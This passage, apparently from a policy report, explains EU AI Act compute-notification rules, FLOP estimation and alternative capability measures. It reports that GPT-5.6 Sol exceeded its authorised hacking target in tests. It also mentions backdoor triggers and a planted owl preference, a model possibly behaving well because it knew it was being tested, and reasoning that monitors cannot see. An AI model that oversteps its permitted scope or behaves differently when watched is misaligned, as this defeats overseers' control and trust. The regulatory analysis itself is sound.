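Reinforcement learning now seems to contribute a good deal to models' abilities. Before September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models that month, it has risen by 14 points a year. Companies use reinforcement learning to teach such models to work through problems at length, though better data and larger pretraining runs may have contributed to the faster rise too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's results, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. This suggests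 that reinforcement learning was producing large gains from a small share. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as people intend), but does not say how much each contributed.

The source of Astra's synthetic data could mislead readers about its behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra never did. Readers who knew the research on hidden traits might have expected Astra to do the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's summary names GPT-5.6 as a source of its synthetic data. The summary is a good reason to test for this behaviour, but only the test could show that Astra behaved differently.

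### The case for judging summaries by their own purpose

A defender of the template could reply that this is too much to expect of it. The summary's stated purpose is to help rightsholders and others with legitimate interests. Other parts of the AI Act deal with danger by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Testing is also more direct, since OpenAI can measure Astra's hacking ability and nobody has to guess at it from a list of websites.

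Publishing more about hazardous data could also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they filtered out, because a collection of the most worrying papers would be useful to people who wanted to misuse it.

The reply is a convincing argument against using the summary as a safety assessment, but information about data is still relevant to safety because it could help reveal what tests miss. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, and the owl preference vanished when Vo and colleagues removed a system prompt. A low score on a biology test may mean that a model lacks the knowledge or only that its answers don't reveal it. Evidence that the provider removed the relevant papers before training, and that the model still lacked the knowledge after researchers tried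 to teach it, supports the first explanation, which is more reassuring.

Most of that evidence is better given to a regulator than to the public. Annex XI of the AI Act already requires providers to document how they cleaned and filtered their data, and the AI Office can ask to see that documentation. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. Filtering is especially valuable for such models, because anyone can download them and remove safeguards added later. For many of them, the public summary is the only account of training data that EU law requires, and providers don't have to say in it whether they removed hazardous biology. A yes-or-no answer would have distinguished O'Brien's filtered models from the unfiltered one without identifying any dangerous papers.

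## When a large training run must be notified

Providers of the largest models must notify the AI Office of how much compute a training run takes, which readers usually can't work out from a training-data summary. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out this duty, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to count the computing operations. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

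### From the threshold to the notice

Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 51, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change.

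The provider must give notice no later than two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Because providers plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use.

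A model can therefore cross the notification threshold after its release. A new version from the same pretraining run doesn't reset the total, even under a new name, and one notice can cover several releases. The European Commission's FAQ acknowledges that determining whether a release is legally a new model may require technical details that aren't public.

The notice can be very short. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require the compute figure and how the provider estimated it, but not the model's expected abilities, its training data or the provider's safety plans. A provider that used the formula 6 × P × D may reveal the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D) when it explains its method, but the guidelines don't expressly require it to. Under the guidelines, providers submit notices through a confidential platform called EU SEND.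 They don't have to wait for a reply before they start training.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

When it sends its notice, a provider can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it. It usually does this by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider should include test results, or forecast results if training isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected use of tools. A provider that contests the classification will therefore tell the AI Office much more than one that accepts it.

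The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. "Most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, so as the leading models improve, it becomes easier to argue that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP isn't one of them. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the same argument would be harder to make at 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

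Safeguards are not grounds for an exception. A provider that trains its model to refuse questions about making pathogens can cite this as a way of reducing the risk, but the model stays in the class. This seems sensible, since users may find ways around a refusal.

Sending arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the information turns out to be misleading.

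### Models the Commission designates itself

If a provider fails to send a required notice, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. The additional duties then apply from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Reach is only one of the criteria, so a model that passes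 this number isn't designated automatically.

For these models, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

Designation is the Act's main remedy for models that are more capable than their compute suggests. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to further rules on the criteria. The Commission can still apply the criteria in Annex XIII, but providers of smaller models have little guidance on when to expect a designation.

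### Which operations count

In general, all compute that contributes to the model's abilities counts toward the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which is for general-purpose models, only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters counts. The table shows how the European Commission applies the rule for the 10^25 threshold.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
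|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that adjusts the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training the models whose parameters the provider merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose output the new model learns from | No |
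| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Providers must count the compute used to generate samples they later discard, because they needed those samples to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts for the same reason.

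Generating these attempts can use enough compute to put a model above the threshold. Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the attempts takes 1 × 10^24 FLOP. Learning from a token takes about six operations per parameter, so learning from the selected attempts takes 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the provider left out the compute used to generate the attempts, it would get 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that it didn't have to notify.

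Merging can have the same effect. A provider might pretrain one model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, make three copies, and use another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train each copy for a different speciality. Each copy's total is then 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the provider averages the three copies' parameters to make a single model, that model's total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the shared pretraining counts only once.

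The exclusion for parent models, by contrast, can keep a model's total below the threshold. For example, a provider might train a model with 200 billion parameters using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then use it to generate 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider could then train a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, for another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train its parent, so it would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, although the model may have learned much of what the parent can do.

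A reasonable argument for this exclusion is that a large model can be used to train dozens of smaller ones, and counting its training compute each time would put even weak small models in the systemic-risk class. But the exclusion also means that a small model's total omits the large amount of compute behind some of its abilities. If such a model were dangerous enough, the Commission would have to designate it as a systemic-risk model.

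### Estimating compute from the model or the hardware

Providers can choose any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines describe two methods.

The architecture-based method counts the operations the model needs. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

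6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the threshold. The result would be the same for a model with a trillion parameters that used only 100 billion of them per token. A provider that mistakenly used all trillion parameters in the formula would get 1.2 × 10^26, which is ten times too high.

The hardware-based method counts what the chips do:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. It is below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

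A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. That peak speed is close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. The cluster passes 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and after 35 days it reaches 1.2 × 10^25, the same total as in the architecture-based example. A provider could use one method to check the other.

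Fairly small changes in the assumptions bring either estimate below the threshold.

| Assumptions | Estimate in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same model, 16 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 80 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 10,000 chips, 35 days, 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
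| The same chips and days, 30% utilisation | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| The same chips, 25 days, 40% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |

A provider can decide the number of tokens in advance, but it can only forecast utilisation, which falls if chips break down or the software runs badly. If the provider plans a run by chips and days, the forecast may determine whether it notifies before training or discovers during training that it has to.

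Many chips can also perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so a provider that trains with 8-bit numbers but calculates its total from the chip's 16-bit speed could report about half the true figure.

The 30% margin is large compared with these differences. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Near the 10^25 threshold, a provider could in good faith estimate 9 × 10^24 for a run that takes 1.15 × 10^25. It wouldn't have to notify on the basis of that estimate, but it would have to keep tracking the total. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty, so the AI Office can examine them if it later doubts the figure.

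### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies train a finished model further. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original had systemic risk, the company must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

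For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In this example, that company may have to notify after a third as much training as a company that knows the figure. The gap grows with the size of the original model, so companies have a reason to ask its provider for the figure.

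A modification can also push a model over 10^25 FLOP for the first time. If a company spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model originally trained with 8 × 10^24, it has used more than a third of the original compute, so it would seem to be the provider of the modified model. The guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing parameters a company builds on. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would seem to owe a notice.

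The Commission says it chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would treat similar modifications differently. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. But smaller modifications can also be dangerous. A company could remove a model's safeguards with far less training, and under the rule of thumb, the original provider would still be the only provider.

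### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company becomes a provider only when it puts a model on the market, yet its notice can be due before training begins. Under the guidelines, a company should therefore notify if it trains a large model "with a view to placing" it on the EU market. A company that intends to use a model only for its own research apparently doesn't have to notify, however large the run.

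Internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market only in some cases. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it counts at least when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or when its use affects people's rights there. A company that used an unreleased model to decide which customers' accounts to close would probably be covered, but one that used it to write experimental code might not be.

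Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the first European requests for information, calls this a structural gap. It notes that the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were still in internal testing, so it is debatable whether the duties applied to them. The break-in is a good argument for closing the gap because it shows that a model can harm people outside the company before it goes on sale.

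### The higher threshold in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to help define which models and developers they cover. Neither law requires a notice when a training run passes that threshold, unlike the 2023 US executive order, which used the same figure.

The run in the worked example, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore require a notice in the EU, but it would use far too little compute for the model to count as a frontier model in either state. With 100 billion active parameters, the model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that total would take about 289 days on the 10,000 chips from the other example, or about 29 days on 100,000 chips.

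According to Huxiu, SB 53 also counts compute from later retraining, so a model can become subject to the law after its first training run. But the main disclosure duties begin at deployment. Huxiu describes state oversight of models in development as indirect because it relies on companies' assessments of the risks of internal use and on yearly outside audits.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public sees

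With 10,000 chips, the run in the hardware example takes 29 days to reach 10^25, so the AI Office should receive notice before then. With 100,000 chips, it takes less than three days, so a provider that made its estimate the day before the run and used the full two weeks could finish training before it notified. The words "without delay" should discourage this. A company that reserves this many chips will also normally know that the run will pass the threshold, and so start its two weeks, much earlier.

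The AI Office then has a compute figure, the method behind it and the chance to ask questions while training continues. The Commission's FAQ encourages informal cooperation at this stage. With a figure of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the office knows that the run is more than twice the notification threshold. It does not know what the provider hopes the model will be able to do, unless the provider volunteers this or contests the classification.

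The public doesn't see the notice, so its main source of information should be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. It is unclear whether that list exists. Secondary sources have reported a first list from May 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines and not to a list.

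Mätzler reports that when the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, it put extra questions to the providers of systemic-risk models, so it presumably has at least a rough idea of which models belong to that class. The Commission did not publish a full list of the companies that received requests, according to Huxiu.

Readers could learn little about compute even from a complete list. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include the figures from the notices or the reason each model is on it, and it allows the Commission to protect trade secrets. A reader who found GPT-6 Astra on the list couldn't tell from its name alone whether its training had passed 10^25 floating-point operations or the Commission had designated it for other reasons. A model's absence wouldn't prove that its training used less compute than that, because the Commission might have accepted its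 provider's arguments for an exception.

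## What training compute shows about a model's abilities and dangers

Lawmakers based the training-run notice on compute because for years compute was a good guide to a model's capabilities. It has become a less reliable guide. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year fell below the compute threshold that California and New York use.

### The case for compute

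A model's errors at predicting text fall in a regular pattern, called a scaling law, as its training compute grows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases much of its case for regulating by compute on scaling laws. Models that predict text better tend to be better at other tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or it pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

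Test scores show a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models that Meta trained with the same methods and data, ability rose by about 0.39 for every tenfold increase in compute, roughly two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to calculate, and a provider can estimate it before training starts. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold is hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute will normally get a weaker model.

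### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as a first filter to identify models that regulators should know about and developers should test, not as a measure of danger. The test results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU's system is similar, because a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify regulators and evaluate the model, but can argue that it is an exception.

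False alarms are tolerable in a first filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its provider does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it has to find out about the model first.

Heim and Koessler expected better training methods to weaken the link between compute and risk, though probably gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. That advice is outdated now that reinforcement learning is an important source of new abilities. Even in 2024, they cited estimates that changes made after pretraining could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute.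 The EU was right to count post-training, but a count of operations still doesn't measure how much ability each one added.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' compute had typically been too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of the models used far less than 10^26 operations.

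Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied in the thread that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but now guesses that Anthropic used half as many chips as that estimate assumed, and a number format in which the chips do fewer operations per second. Those changes would reduce the total to roughly a quarter of the earlier estimate.

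California's and New York's laws cover a developer once it trains any model with more than 10^26 operations. If Fable or Mythos crossed that threshold, the laws cover Anthropic however little compute its other models used. But the duty to report critical safety incidents applies only to frontier models, which excludes models below the threshold.

Suppose a developer trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later trained a more capable one with 6 × 10^25. The developer would have to report a critical safety incident caused by the older model, but might not have to report one caused by the newer model. Neither law would cover a rival that had trained only a model like the newer one.

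Such a rival could exist before long. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could keep up with the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model. This undermines the argument that a compute threshold is hard to evade. Using less compute makes a model worse if the training methods stay the same, but a developer whose methods improve quickly can stay below the threshold and still release better models each year.

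Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which the EU already uses. The disclosure doesn't show how many Claude models exceed 10^25, since "far less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. The AI Office should know the number from the notices it receives.

Compute still matters. Nesov points out that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Few organisations can afford that. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating data.

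### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate from a simple equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's ability and F its training compute. The number k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. They then found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. Better methods can therefore replace some of the compute, and the amount needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year by this factor:

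e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, a thirty-sixth as many. That is less than three times the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose. Lowering California's threshold tenfold, as Anthropic wants, would offset about 15 months of progress.

The rate is very uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the least compute anyone has needed to reach each level of ability, and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold gain each year for 2023 to 2025, counting improvements from post-training. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was about threefold.

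| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute for the same ability after two years, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^25 |
| 3 times | Earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | Low end of the catch-up estimate | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 4 × 10^21 |

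A commenter in the forum discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that inefficient models inflate the catch-up figure. xAI's Grok 3 and some of Meta's models used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so the next developers to match them looked extraordinarily efficient. Without those models, the commenter expects a result close to earlier ones. The objection is reasonable, but it also matters for regulation. If regulators base a threshold on an inefficient model, better developers may already be able to match that model using less compute than the threshold.

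The estimate for two years ahead may also be wrong because efficiency gains may depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they learned to balance a model's size better against its amount of training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones, so a gain measured at 10^25 operations may overstate the gain for someone with only 2.8 × 10^23. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

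Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in abilities in recent years, but public estimates fit this only loosely. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute grows about fourfold a year. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using 24 times as much compute each year, and better methods account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows threefold, they account for 44%. Kaplan can see Anthropic's own figures, which may be higher.

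### How many models will cross each threshold

Efficient models can fall below a fixed compute threshold, while more models exceed it as training budgets grow. In April 2025, about 30 publicly known models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) both forecast rapid growth in the number of models above such thresholds.

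| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | Not given | Over 200 (60 to 500) |

Kumar and Manning projected all the compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI started by projecting the largest run of each year from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they aren't independent. Epoch AI's ranges come from separate scenarios for investment and competition, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% confidence intervals.

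The start of 2027 is weeks away, and Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt that there are 30 models above 10^26. Where companies don't publish their compute, the database relies on outside estimates, which have been too high for Claude. Epoch AI also left algorithmic progress out of its forecast because it had little evidence of how better methods affect spending on training. Anthropic seems to have used some of its gains from better methods to train frontier models with less compute than outsiders assumed.

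Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run. Setting it at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady workload for a regulator. It would still miss some efficient models. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not have disclosed.

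### What a compute figure leaves out

Letting a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 or o3 work longer on a problem can improve its answers without further training. The operations it performs for a user don't count towards its training compute. Two customers can therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they pay.

A model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Models may have improved most where they can look things up, run programs and try again, or companies may have trained them less for the restricted test. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

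Compute is even less informative when a smaller model is distilled from a stronger one, because the smaller model's total leaves out the stronger one's training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the final run's compute may explain little of what such models can do. Their sixfold rate therefore doesn't include reductions in compute from distillation.

How a model is used affects how dangerous it is, even if its abilities stay the same. A model that helps five researchers does less damage when it fails than one that manages payments for thousands of companies. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users as a criterion alongside training compute, although nobody knows that number before release.

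A larger model may also behave better. 机器之心 reports audit scores for four Claude models that Anthropic post-trained at about the same time, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. If the pattern is real, training with more compute makes a model capable of more harm but less likely to attempt it.

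### Pretraining loss

Most of the other measures developers have proposed would come too late to replace compute as the trigger for an early notice, but a regulator could use them afterwards to decide which models need attention.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these models have perplexities of 2 and 4.

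*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in November 2026. The proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is for developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

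Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at about 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months.

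The main drawback of pretraining loss is that it can't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's ability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

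A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic all had a loss of 0.279, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

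Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because loss is averaged per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, and the negative logarithms for the word add up to 1.2 for each model. The average is 1.2 for a model that treats the word as one token and 0.6 for a model that splits it into two. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any common limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI measures its models on its own private code.

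A developer could easily make its loss look worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished product could be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Developers might also respond to a limit by using smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes the reasoning harder for people to monitor. Neither has enough evidence yet to settle which risk is greater.

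### Combined test scores

A combined score measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning and distillation. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI uses for its index, assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The number a determines how quickly the score rises as the model improves. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 results from 38 tests, which let them compare models that had no tests in common.

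A single combined score doesn't show what a model is particularly good at. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index in September 2026, at 166, but didn't lead on software engineering. The tests in Ho and colleagues' data lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could become much better at helping with biological weapons while its combined score barely changed.

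The score also depends on who calculates it. Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5.1 below Astra's 166, but Anthropic, which tests Claude in its best internal configuration, gives the same model 174.6 on its own version of the index. A law with a threshold of 170 would have to specify the tests, the time allowed and the tools, and update them as models improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

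Companies normally want high scores, but a legal limit would give them a reason to want low ones. They could lower a model's score by testing it with little time to think or without its usual tools. Kaplan argues that this is harder to get away with than manipulating loss, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one, and auditors could catch the lie. The argument is convincing for models on sale but weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer can compare the reported score with the model's work.

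### Shares of compute by purpose

Regulators could also ask how a company divides its compute among training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it.

The division would reveal the experiments behind better training methods, which don't appear in the compute figure for any one model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling research compute alone would make progress about 37% faster. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing more of the work, but Tadepalli estimates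 that share at under half once the growth in research compute is included. If this is right, a regulator that wants to know how fast abilities will grow should ask about a company's research compute as well as its largest training run. It would still need tests to find out what any particular model can do.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a disclosure could work. The company logs the hours, type of work and model for every job on its chips. It then classifies each job and publishes the totals. In the paper's example, a company that isn't trying to slow down spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 20% for a company that is.

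A company could cheat by logging experiments as customer use or safety work. Even an honest company would find some jobs hard to classify, since teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive the auditors.

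A regulator would need to know a company's total computing power as well as the percentage used for capability research, because even accurate percentages could mislead. If a company cut that percentage from 66% to 20% but quadrupled its number of chips, it would be using about a fifth more computing power for capability research.

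## What counts as a reportable incident and who is told

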